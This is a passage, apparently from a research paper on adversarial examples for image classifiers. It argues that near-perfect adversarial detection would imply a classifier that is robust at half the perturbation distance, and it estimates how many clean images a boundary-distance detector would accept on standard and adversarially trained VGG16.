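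If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z, the search will find an accepted point, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of z. Any other accepted point the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct too. The new classifier therefore labels every such z correctly.

Zhang and colleagues say the search takes too much computation for this classifier to be deployed. But the construction shows that near-perfect detection with few false positives would imply that a highly robust classifier exists at half the distance. Any reason to doubt that such a classifier exists is therefore also a reason to doubt the detection claim.

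A detector can use boundary distance by rejecting any input less than ε/2 from the decision boundary. If a clean image is more than ε/2 from the boundary, the distance bound implies that its adversarial example is less than ε/2 away, so the detector accepts the clean image and rejects the adversarial example. But it also rejects clean images closer than ε/2, and it may accept some of the adversarial examples made from them.

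With this lower threshold, attacks of up to 0.1 can be detected if the classifier is robust within 0.05 of the clean image. Based on the false-positive rates above, about 85% of clean images meet this condition on the standard VGG16 and about 96% on the adversarially trained one.
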